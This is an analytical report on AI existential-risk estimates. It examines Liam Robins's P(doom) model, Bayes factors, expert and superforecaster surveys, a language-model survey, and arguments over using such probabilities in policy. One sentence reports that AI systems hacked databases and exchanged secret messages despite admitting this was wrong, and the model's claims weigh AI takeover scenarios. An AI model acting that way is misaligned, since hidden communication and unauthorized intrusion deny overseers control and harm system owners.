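Meyer's prototype has to fill in numbers that authors leave out, but Liam Robins published all of his. He did so first in June 2025, when he was studying mathematics at George Washington University, and again in August 2026 with the same list of claims. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Robins (2025) claims no special insight into AI, says several of the questions are beyond his expertise, and admits that one of his probabilities is "based on nothing but vibes". His results are weak evidence about the size of the risk, but they show in unusual detail how a model's estimate changes when its author changes his mind.

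The table gives the probability Robins assigned to each of Shapira's eleven claims against doom. It has two columns for 2025 because he revised the first version within two weeks.

| Claim | 12 June 2025 | Late June 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI isn't coming soon (by 2040) | 15% | 15% | 5% |
| 2. AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 3. AI won't be a physical threat | 1% | 1% | 1% |
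| 4. Intelligence yields moral goodness | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| 5 and 6. People will spot a misaligned AGI and stop it | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| 7. AI won't try to conquer the universe | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 8. Superalignment is a tractable problem | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 9. Once we solve superalignment, we'll enjoy peace | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 10. Unaligned superintelligence will spare us | 1% | 1% | 1% |
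| 11. AI doomerism is bad epistemology | none | none | none |
| Inside view of doom | 30.63% | about 37.5% | 42.22% |

*Superalignment* means getting AI systems that are far more intelligent than people to act as their creators wish. The *inside view* in the last row is the estimate that follows from the claims alone. Robins merged and reworded claims 5 and 6, which were originally about a safe development process and a manageable pace of progress. He gave claim 11 no number because the difficulty of predicting the future counts against confident optimists as much as confident pessimists.

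The list looks like a chain model in which doom requires every claim to be false. Multiplying the chances that each is false, however, gives only 6.6% for 2026 (calculated). Robins used a flowchart in which claim 9 matters only if AI turns out to have acceptable goals. This formula reproduces his 2026 result:

inside view = 0.95 × (0.51 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.70 × 0.99 + 0.49 × 0.20) = 42.22%

The 0.95 is the chance of AGI by 2040, and 0.51 is the chance that claims 4, 7 and 8 all fail, leaving an AI with dangerous goals. The next four factors are the chances that claims 2, 3, 5–6 and 10 also fail. The last term covers the case where the AI's goals are acceptable (a 49% chance) but peace doesn't follow. Dangerous goals contribute 32.9 percentage points to the total and the failure of peace contributes 9.3 (calculated). The same formula reproduces both 2025 results to within a tenth of a percentage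 point.

### The factors that fixed the 2025 answer

In 2025 Robins treated the inside view as a prior and multiplied it by three "Bayes factors":

- 0.75, because past predictions of humanity's doom have failed
- 0.2, because superforecasters think humanity will probably be fine
- 0.6, because AI developers and top government officials seem to think so too

Together, the three factors cut the estimate 11-fold, from 30.63% to the 2.76% in the original title. The 2026 post gives the earlier estimate as 3.38%. Robins explained the change to Shapira in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, a debate released in July 2025. After reading an Anthropic paper on agentic misalignment, he had cut his probability that AGI would be aligned with human interests by default from 40% to 15%. That probability was the largest part of claim 7, which fell from 50% to 25%. This raised the inside view to about 37.5%,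 which the same three factors reduced to 3.38%, and he changed the title.

Robins multiplied the probability by his Bayes factors, which should multiply the odds. Applying them to the odds would have given 5.1% instead of 3.38% (calculated). The mistake matters more when the inside-view probability is higher. For somebody whose claims implied a 95% chance of doom, Robins's method would give 8.6%, while Bayes' theorem would give 63% (calculated).

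The three factors multiply to 0.09, so no set of answers to the eleven claims could have produced a result above 9%. A commenter on the 2025 post pointed out this limit and argued that the factors had largely determined the outcome. The commenter also guessed that Robins would have picked different factors if the claims had led him to a different result, which would make the plausible range even narrower. Robins believed the risk was between 1% and 5% before he started. He acknowledged that evidence for something its author already believes is a warning sign of confirmation bias, but said he had written in good faith.

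Shapira raised the same suspicion in the debate by asking Robins for his gut estimate, which was 3%. Robins replied that the factors described the considerations already behind his intuition. That may well be true, but then the calculation doesn't independently support the intuition.

By the end of the debate he had raised the factors to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, which took the estimate to about 8%. An hour of conversation, largely about the factors, had moved the estimate by almost five points, while the Anthropic paper, which he found persuasive enough to halve claim 7, had moved it by only 0.6. Shapira also read out endorsements of Yudkowsky and Soares's book by former national security officials, and Robins said that one of them made him more worried. These endorsements are weak evidence, because a publisher could probably find a few worried former officials whether or not AI was going to cause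 extinction.

### Why an opinion isn't a likelihood ratio

The factor of 0.2 for superforecasters means that they are five times as likely to be this unworried in a world that avoids catastrophe as in one heading for it. Since the first probability can't exceed 100%, the second can't exceed 20%. In at least 80% of worlds heading for catastrophe, superforecasters would already have to be more worried than they are in ours. Robins gave no argument that they can see that far ahead. If the decisive evidence hasn't appeared yet, they would give low estimates in both kinds of world, and the ratio would be close to 1.

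The right likelihood ratio also depends on the person hearing the opinion. If Robins knew that the superforecasters were perfectly calibrated and had already considered everything he knew, he should adopt their number, whatever his own had been. Moving from 42.22% to the superforecasters' later figure of 0.88% takes a likelihood ratio of about 1/82, but moving from 10% takes only about 1/13 (calculated). The two opinions rest on much of the same evidence, so the ratio has to correct for how he interpreted that evidence, which differs from person to person.

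In the debate, Robins defended deference with the example of someone who is 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous. That person should drop below 10% on learning that experts overwhelmingly consider vaccines safe. The example works because we know the experts based their opinion on data about what happened to vaccinated people, and they would probably have noticed widespread harm. To use superforecasters' opinions about AI in the same way, Robins would need a similar account of what they have seen and how they would have reacted to danger.

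The 0.12% that he took as the superforecasters' view in 2025 was actually the median of the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project. A commenter objected that the institute had deliberately recruited sceptics, so their answers revealed little about superforecasters in general.

### Why he dropped two of the factors

In 2026 Robins called it a mistake to have cut his inside-view estimate by more than a factor of ten. He rejected the historical factor partly because of survivorship, which Shapira had already persuaded him was a problem for calling it a Bayes factor. He also thought he had used the wrong reference class, because some of the people warning about AI are leading researchers in the field, while most prophets of doom knew little about the science they invoked. The only other case he could find of leading experts warning that their own field might cause extinction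 was nuclear weapons.

His argument about insiders at least took the form of a likelihood ratio. He reasoned that AI developers aren't suicidal, so they are more likely to carry on if the technology is safe. A reader who worked in government told him to discard the part about officials, saying they know much less about emerging risks than he assumed. A year later he agreed and called his earlier argument "incredibly politically naive". Developers might believe in the danger and continue anyway because they value the benefits, because they are racing competitors, or because they don't mind AI replacing humanity. If they would continue whether or not the technology is safe, their continuing is no evidence of safety.

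The insiders had also stopped being quiet. In a July 2026 statement that Robins cites, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI laboratories asked the US government to help set the pace of development. If silence had been evidence of safety, this alarm should have been evidence of danger. For instance, a factor of 0.6 would fit insiders who stay calm in 90% of safe worlds and 54% of doomed ones. They would sound the alarm in the other 10% and 46%, giving an alarm a likelihood ratio of 4.6 (calculated). Robins removed the old factor but didn't add one for the alarm. That makes sense if he now thinks insiders' public behaviour reveals little about the risk, but less if he thinks their warnings are informative.

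### Where the fivefold rise came from

He kept only the adjustment for superforecasters, and changed its form. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, their median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 0.88%. Robins gave that figure a weight of 60% and his inside view the remaining 40%:

0.60 × 0.88% + 0.40 × 42.22% = 17.42%

He described the 60% as a reduction from the 80% he had given superforecasters in 2025. Multiplying the inside view by 0.2 is indeed the same as giving an 80% weight to an estimate of zero, so it is possible to move from the old rule to the new one in steps (calculated):

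| Change, applied in order | Result |
|---|---|
| 2025 estimate | 3.4% |
| Drop the factors for history and insiders | 7.5% |
| Reduce the superforecasters' weight from 80% to 60% | 15.0% |
| Use 0.88% for them instead of zero | 15.5% |
| Use the 2026 inside view | 17.4% |

The new rule accounts for about 12 of the 14 points, and the new probabilities for the claims account for about two. If the changes are made in the opposite order, the new probabilities account for even less, because the 2026 inside view would have given 3.8% under the 2025 factors.

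The inside view changed less than its inputs. Applied separately to the late June 2025 version, the revised claim 1 adds 4.4 points, the revised claim 4 also adds 4.4, and the revised claim 5–6 subtracts 3.5 (calculated). Robins lowered claim 4 partly because AI systems had hacked databases and exchanged secret messages while admitting that this was wrong. But he raised claim 5–6 because such incidents had alarmed the laboratories and officials into looking for remedies. Together, these two revisions raise the inside view by only 0.2 points, so almost all of the net increase came from his greater confidence that AGI will arrive by 2040.

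The new evidence and the new rule aren't completely separate. Robins trusted superforecasters less partly because they had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did. The insiders' warnings were also new. Both affected his estimate through the rule rather than through the probabilities of the claims. The starting point for measuring the change is also debatable. His estimate roughly doubled if measured from the 8% he reached in the debate.

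### Linear and log-odds weighting

Robins calls the 60% "largely arbitrary" and notes that he could have adjusted his estimate logarithmically. That would mean averaging the log odds of the two estimates, which is a weighted form of the geometric mean of odds. The choice matters a great deal when the estimates are as far apart as 42.22% and 0.88% (calculated):

| Weight on superforecasters | Linear | Log-odds |
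|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25.7% | 11.1% |
| 60% | 17.4% | 4.9% |
| 80% | 9.1% | 2.1% |

Log-odds weighting of the same two opinions, with the same 60% weight, gives less than a third of his published figure. The estimates in the table range from 2.1% to 25.7%, although they all use his 2026 probabilities for the claims. A reader who knew only that his estimate had risen from 3.38% to 4.9% would be unlikely to think he had changed his mind.

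The linear rule makes sense if there is a 60% chance that the superforecasters have taken account of everything Robins knows and judged it correctly, and a 40% chance that their opinion contains no useful information. He should adopt their number in the first case and keep his own in the second, and averaging over the two cases gives exactly 17.42%. Log-odds weighting fits better if both sides are making noisy judgements about the same evidence.

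Even under the linear rule, the 60% has to represent how much he trusts the superforecasters after hearing their answer. He took the gap between 42% and 0.88% as a strong sign that something was wrong with his inside view. The problem could also be with the superforecasters' view, and the size of the gap alone doesn't show which.

Past accuracy is a limited guide to whom to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared forecasts from 2022 on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. These results give no clear reason to assign superforecasters 60% of the weight and experts, who tend to put the risk higher, none. They also can't show how well either group forecasts events decades away.

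### Two different catastrophes

The two numbers that Robins averaged don't describe the same event. The superforecasters estimated the chance that AI kills at least 10% of humanity, which he acknowledges is a weaker condition than extinction. Their probability of extinction is therefore at most 0.88%, and probably lower. His model also includes outcomes that their question leaves out, because its 9.3 points for the failure of peace could include a permanent dictatorship in which few people die. Without those points, the inside view would be 32.9% and the final estimate 13.7% (calculated).

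Doom and extinction can have very different probabilities. In a comment under the 2025 post, the forecaster Peter Wildeford put doom at 20% to 30% and literal extinction below 5%. His figure for doom includes futures in which people survive but lose power over what happens to them.

The dates don't match either. Robins's model counts every world without AGI by 2040 as safe, but he compares its result with a forecast for 2050. The superforecasters' medians were 0.1% for 2030 and 2.4% for 2100. Those figures would give 16.9% and 18.3% under his linear rule, so the choice of date hardly matters there. With log-odds weighting they would give 1.4% and 8.7% (calculated). The linear rule is less sensitive because it always includes 40% of his inside view, which is 16.9%, and the result can't fall below that whatever the superforecasters predict.

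## How the inputs vary among experts, forecasters and language models

Robins used the superforecasters' 0.88% as if it were an instrument reading, but survey answers depend on who answers, how the question is worded and what form the answer must take. Any prior or step probability that a modeller takes from a survey depends on these factors too.

### Three wordings of one question

In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Each respondent saw one of three questions, chosen at random, about the chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

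| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23.0 |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26.0 |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 |

Any catastrophe caused by a failure to control advanced AI is also caused by AI advances, so the second probability should not be higher than the first. But its mean was 3.2 points higher, a gap of about 2.7 standard errors (calculated), and it was also higher in a smaller 2022 survey, at 20.5% compared with 15.7%. Each respondent saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. Naming a mechanism may have made the catastrophe easier to imagine. The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but people tend to answer in round numbers, so a few changed answers near the middle can produce a jump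 of that size.

Adding a 100-year deadline lowered the mean by only 1.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Either researchers expect most of the risk to fall within a century or they paid little attention to the deadline.

Depending on the wording of the question, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or higher. One passage in the paper has "greater than 10%" instead, which can't be right for the 51.4% figure. That figure must come from the wording with a median answer of 10%, and no more than half of respondents can be above the median.

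The same researchers also answered a question that assumed machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. They divided 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. This question should have drawn higher answers than the extinction questions, because it assumed the technology would arrive and its worst category was at least as broad. But the mean for that category was only 9%, probably because splitting the 100% among all the outcomes left less for the worst.

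Wording has an even larger effect on the dates used in a chain model. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents how likely human-level AI was by given years, and the other half in what year its probability would reach given levels. The date with a 50% chance was 34 years away in the first group and 17 in the second. Combining both groups gave 2047, but a similar question about automating every *occupation*, rather than every *task*, gave 2116. In a model that runs to 2070, like Carlsmith's, using 2047 would put the feasibility step above 50%, while using 2116 would put it below.

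These two questions also differed in other ways. For example, respondents considered several specific jobs before they estimated when all jobs would be automated. But the pattern goes back to the first survey in the series, for which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports framing effects in all of the prediction questions.

Respondents' answers about risk also seem only loosely connected to their answers about timing. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for a 50% chance of human-level AI moved 13 years earlier, which in Carlsmith's model would leave less time to learn how to control it. But the mean answer to the general extinction question only rose from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the mean for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%. A fourth survey followed in 2024, and in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* listed its results as "coming soon".

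Only 15% of the invited researchers took part in the 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues kept the subject vague in the invitations to avoid attracting people with strong views, and they found no sign of a large response bias. But respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates, perhaps because thinking about the risk raises people's estimates or because worried people think about it more.

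### Superforecasters and specialists

*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports results from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with both specialists and superforecasters. The median specialist gave human extinction from any cause a 6% chance by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave it 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%.

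The table shows the median chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The last row contains the figures Robins cited from the institute's 2026 survey.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

The figures in the last row come from a secondary source. The Forecasting Research Institute's own post on the 2026 survey gives experts' forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress but doesn't include these superforecaster medians.

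If the figures are right, the superforecasters' longer-range estimates hardly changed in four years, although their estimate for 2030 rose tenfold. Over the same period, AI advanced faster than either they or the specialists had expected, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's check of the tournament's near-term questions. In the 2026 survey, the median expert's probability of catastrophe by 2100 was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. A forecaster who accepted that relationship would need a good reason to leave their long-range estimate almost unchanged after such a surprise. The medians can't show whether the superforecasters had one, and the two panels may have included different people.

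In the 2026 survey, superforecasters gave a median chance of 70% that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the general public. Their low estimates concern the step from a serious accident to a global catastrophe. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument likewise mainly doubted its last three premises.

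Estimates also depend on which experts are asked. The 2022 specialists gave a catastrophe by 2100 a 12% chance, while the institute's 2026 expert panel gave it only 10% even if AI progress is rapid. For its 2023 project, the institute recruited two groups because they disagreed, and their final medians were 20% and 0.12%. Some individual estimates are higher. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the risk of extinction at about 50% with no deadline. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

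Surveys that define catastrophe more broadly produce higher figures. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. They judged that, without new mitigation, 18 of the 24 had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome within five years. An outcome could count as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, so a large financial loss with no deaths could qualify. Using one of these figures as a probability of extinction would therefore be a mistake, even if every expert were perfectly calibrated.

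Karger and colleagues noticed that the tournament participants most convinced of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and that they overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. The paper suggests that people search more selectively for supporting evidence when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. If so, the long-range forecasts that matter most for modeling extinction may also be the least reliable.

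Many forecasters gave very small probabilities. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* puts the 5th percentile of the tournament's AI extinction forecasts, excluding zeros, at about 1.2 in 100 million per year, or roughly one in a million by 2100 (calculated). Someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely could write one in a million or 1%, and the answer format may influence which they choose.

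### Percentages and "one in X"

The institute asked members of the public for probabilities in two formats and got very different answers. When 912 college graduates gave percentages, their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance, and the median was 1 in 30 million, lower by a factor of 600,000 (calculated). For extinction from any cause, the median went from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

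The prior varies more than any other input in this report. Someone who starts at 2% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 49 to reach 50%, while someone who starts at 1 in 30 million needs a ratio of about 30 million (calculated).

However, the follow-up changed the format and also showed participants ten examples of probabilities before they answered, including a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. The examples may have lowered the answers regardless of the format. To separate the two effects, researchers could show some people the same rare events as percentages and others "one in X" examples of common events, such as a fair die landing on five.

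Research on other risks suggests that format alone has some effect. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find a risk less threatening when it is expressed as a percentage rather than a frequency, so a 5% chance sounds milder than 1 in 20. Someone who wants to convey "very unlikely" might therefore choose a larger number when writing a percentage. This fits the direction of the institute's result, but is unlikely to explain a factor of 600,000.

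Public estimates are not consistently 2%, even when everyone answers in percentages. An earlier US survey by Rethink Priorities found a median of around 15% for extinction from AI by 2100, although the most common answer was about 1%.

The experiment didn't include experts or superforecasters. Grace and colleagues think the format might also affect AI researchers' answers to some extent, but that quantitative training could reduce the effect. Even a much smaller effect, a factor of 50, would lower the researchers' median from 5% to 0.1%. The low answers aren't necessarily better, since a list of lightning strikes and presidents may bias people downward, and a scale from 0 to 100 may bias them upward.

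### An audience before and after a talk

Opinions can also change in about an hour. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Audience questions took another 13 minutes. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys.

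The question was close to the general one in the 2023 survey of researchers, but the median answer before the talk was already in the 40–60% band, compared with the researchers' 5%. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title, so they were not a random sample. They also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and they chose from seven bands instead of entering their own number. The lowest band was "under 5%", so someone whose estimate was 4% would have given the same answer as someone whose estimate was one in a million.

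After the event the median rose one band, to 60–80%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. Of the other 35, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it. People who had heard less about the subject beforehand were more likely to raise their estimate. Among the 15 who had heard a little about it, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average rise of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Average confidence also rose, most among the newcomers.

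Some of this may be legitimate learning, because a good argument is new information to a newcomer who hasn't heard it before. Some may be social pressure, which Kestin and Soares acknowledge anonymous polling can't eliminate. They were the event's moderator and speaker, and nobody ran a comparison event with a sceptical speaker. If a sceptical talk had moved newcomers 12 points the other way, their answers would mainly reflect which speaker they had heard most recently.

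Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall shift. It compares two hypotheses about the audience: that 29 in 35 of those who change their answer will raise it, and that rises and falls are equally likely. Taking the 29 in 35 from the data gives the largest possible ratio. If every proportion from 0% to 100% is equally likely beforehand, the same answers give about 590 to 1 (calculated). That is still strong evidence that the event raised people's estimates, but it is not evidence about whether they were right to raise them.

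### Two hundred and forty-one language models

Language models' estimates vary much less than researchers' do. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, the psychologist Julian Kauk put the general question from the 2023 survey to 241 models from 33 developers in November 2026. The models' mean answer was 10.2% and their median was 10.0%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23.0 for the researchers surveyed in 2023, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%.

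The comparison slightly understates the models' spread, because each model's figure is an average of five runs while each researcher answered once. Kauk's reliability figures suggest that single runs would have a standard deviation of about 6 points (calculated), still only about a quarter of the researchers'.

More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at an input price of $0.03 per million tokens (the units of text that models process) to 13.2% at $16. The odds roughly doubled over a more than 500-fold increase in price, which is a small effect compared with the disagreement among people. Newer models' estimates were no higher than those of older models, but they varied less, with a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points instead of 5.5. Longer reasoning barely changed the estimates, though it raised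 the upper end of the models' 90% ranges.

Kauk concludes that the models' 241 similar answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. The models learned from much of the same text, including published surveys of experts, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, polls, experts, researchers or forecasters. The usual formula gives the average answer a standard error of only 0.3 points (calculated), but it assumes that the answers are independent.

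If each model's error has the same variance, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, then averaging n models is as informative as averaging this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors of 241 models have a correlation of 0.5, their answers are equivalent to about two independent estimates, or just under ten if the correlation is 0.1 (calculated). Nobody knows the true correlation, and it can't be inferred from the narrow spread of the answers, because an error that every model shares moves all the answers together.

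The models' 10% estimate, like the superforecasters' opinions, is evidence only if it would be different in a world heading for catastrophe than in a safe one. If the models mostly repeat what people have written, any such difference comes from human opinion, so a forecaster who has already counted the expert surveys would count some of the same opinions twice.

The higher estimates from expensive models are a possible exception. More capable models might have information about their own abilities that the published surveys don't contain, but they might also have been trained on more of the literature on AI risk or trained differently to discuss it. Kauk suggests withholding published estimates from a model's training data and checking whether its answer stays the same. He used a single English prompt that asked for a probability between 0 and 1, so we also don't know whether models would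 give answers far below 10% in a "one in X" format.

### What a spread of opinion measures

The next table shows how new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 would change priors taken from these groups. The last column is calculated.

| Source of the prior | Event | Median | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| College graduates, "one in X" | Extinction by 2100 | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 3 million |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3.7% |
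| College graduates, percentages | Extinction by 2100 | 2% | 17% |
| Specialists, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 24% |
| AI researchers, general wording | Extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 34% |
| AI researchers, loss-of-control wording | Extinction or disempowerment | 10% | 53% |
| Harvard audience before the talk | Extinction or disempowerment | about 50% | 91% |

The choice of summary statistic also affects the posterior. With the researchers' mean of 16.2% instead of their median of 5%, the posterior for the general wording would be 66% (calculated). The geometric mean of odds can't be calculated for that question because the answers ranged from 0% to 100%, which would mean multiplying zero by infinity.

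The middle 90% of the researchers' answers, from 0% to 70%, shows how much researchers disagree and is not a 90% confidence interval for the risk. If the survey had reached only researchers who had the same teacher, the range might have been 4% to 6%, and the danger would have been the same. The 95% confidence interval for the mean of the 1,321 answers, about 15.0% to 17.4% (calculated), is just as misleading if read as a range for the risk. A larger sample would narrow it, but would only estimate researchers' average answer more precisely.

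Disagreement does set a minimum on how wrong individuals are. Suppose r is the best estimate that anyone could make from the evidence available. Across any group:

average squared error = (group mean − r)² + (standard deviation)²

Whatever r is, the researchers' typical error, measured as the square root of this average, must be at least 23 points. The language models' minimum is only 4.6 points, but their narrow spread sets no maximum. If r were 50%, their typical error would be 40 points despite their agreement (calculated). A wide spread therefore proves that many people in a group are far from the best estimate, but everyone in a group that agrees closely could be far from it too.

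The spread of answers also doesn't show how unsure each person is. Respondents to the extinction question in the 2023 survey each gave a single number, so a researcher who settled on 5% after years of thought and one who picked it in a few seconds would have given the same answer.

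## What such probabilities can justify

A researcher who picks 5% in a few seconds can influence a government if that answer is included in a survey median. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should disregard such figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For example, a restriction on releasing open AI models burdens companies and users now, and they are entitled to ask where the probability used to justify it came from.

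One way to justify a probability might be to count similar cases. Car insurers do this, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers they choose, which is good enough for setting premiums. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can learn nothing from animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Freitas-Groff's priors range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, which supports their argument.

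A tested theory can sometimes make up for a lack of observed cases. Astronomers have never observed an extinction-level asteroid impact, but they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact it would take to darken the skies and ruin world agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory linking progress in AI to loss of control.

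The remaining basis for such probabilities is personal judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of superforecasters gave 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the forecasters' written reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

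They also list reasons forecasters might overestimate the risk, for example that AI research attracts people who think AI will change the world. They leave out reasons for underestimating it, because they place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. That may be a fair rule for a political debate, but it doesn't show which way the estimates are wrong.

### Alexander's defence of one-off probabilities

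*In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives five arguments for assigning probabilities to unrepeatable events. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with him. They accept such probabilities in principle and object only to basing policy on estimates of AI extinction risk, so Alexander's arguments answer their objection only where those arguments also show that a particular estimate is reliable.

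He begins with clarity, since "unlikely" could mean 5% or 25%, and a space agency planning a Mars landing might act differently on each. This is a good reason to state beliefs as numbers, though listeners may still misunderstand them. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower.

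Alexander also argues that a probability doesn't have to show how much its author knows. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin that is biased in an unknown direction. He is right that the difference doesn't matter for a single bet on the next toss, but it does matter to someone who can watch more tosses before betting. After ten heads in a row, the chance of another is still 50% for the fair coin, but it is 92% for the biased coin if every bias was equally likely at the start (calculated). A government deciding whether to act now or fund more research needs to know how much new evidence could change its estimate.

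Alexander's strongest argument uses the example of Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters, giving a president a 17% chance of impeachment. Events the team calls 17% likely happen about 17% of the time, other good forecasters arrive at similar figures, and an oil trader who relies on the team's numbers will do better than one who guesses. Alexander sees no reason to deny that a number with these properties is the chance of the event. Forecasts of AI extinction lack most of these properties, because nobody can check their calibration and good forecasters disagree widely.

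Alexander rejects the complaint that people use probabilities as a substitute for reasoning. He compares citing the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's 20% estimate of catastrophe to citing climatologists' belief in global warming, since both point to arguments that convinced an expert. But climatologists largely agree. Someone who cites Bengio's 20% can expect the other side to cite another expert's 1%, and then both sides have to discuss the arguments anyway.

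Finally, he accepts that estimates about AI deserve less confidence than those about impeachment, but thinks a probability is still the best way to express them. He argues that someone with no knowledge should say 50%, and that people who find this absurd must know something relevant, such as that most technologies don't destroy the world. The hosts of the podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* dispute the 50%. The figure does depend on how the question divides the possibilities. Someone who knew nothing and spread their belief evenly over extinction, collapse, disempowerment and safety would give extinction 25%. Alexander's more modest claim about expressing estimates as probabilities still holds, since a person who has weighed the arguments can report the probability they reached, but readers still need a reason to rely on it.

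### Scoring a forecast of extinction

A good track record would be one such reason. Forecasters are *calibrated* if the events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Calibration isn't enough, because someone who gives every day the average chance of rain is calibrated but can't tell you which days are more likely to be wet. Researchers therefore use scoring rules that also measure how well forecasters distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The *logarithmic score* is the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened.

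The table shows the penalties under both rules for two forecasts of a rare event (calculated, with natural logarithms).

| Forecast | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Logarithmic, no event | Logarithmic, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 1 in a million | almost 0 | 1.00 | 0.000001 | 13.8 |

The two forecasts differ by a factor of 10,000, but they score almost the same if the event doesn't happen. Their Brier scores are nearly equal even if it does happen.

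Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show how hard it is to detect a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. One forecaster gives the true probability of every event, and a second does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, each must make about a hundred million forecasts before we can be 95% sure that the first will score better under the logarithmic rule, and about a trillion under the Brier rule.

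Those numbers assume that the two people forecast different events, so luck in which events each person gets hides the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, about 100,000 questions are enough under the logarithmic rule, or about 1,000 if every event has a true probability below 1% (calculated). Overestimates of small risks are therefore easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor claim, but a forecaster would still need a long record on rare events, which few people have.

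Even if forecasters had a perfect record on other rare events, their forecasts of extinction would be hard to test. If humans die out, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If humans survive until 2100, that outcome will favour the superforecasters' median of 0.38% over the specialists' 3% by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1 (calculated). A forecaster who cared only about their score would do best to answer 0%, because the forecasts can be scored only if humans survive.

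Researchers have tried to avoid waiting for outcomes by rewarding people for predicting one another's forecasts. This worked as well as ordinary scoring for questions about Covid-19 policies. With AI, future forecasters could simply copy the published medians from earlier tournaments, so their forecasts could agree more closely even if they knew no more than earlier forecasters.

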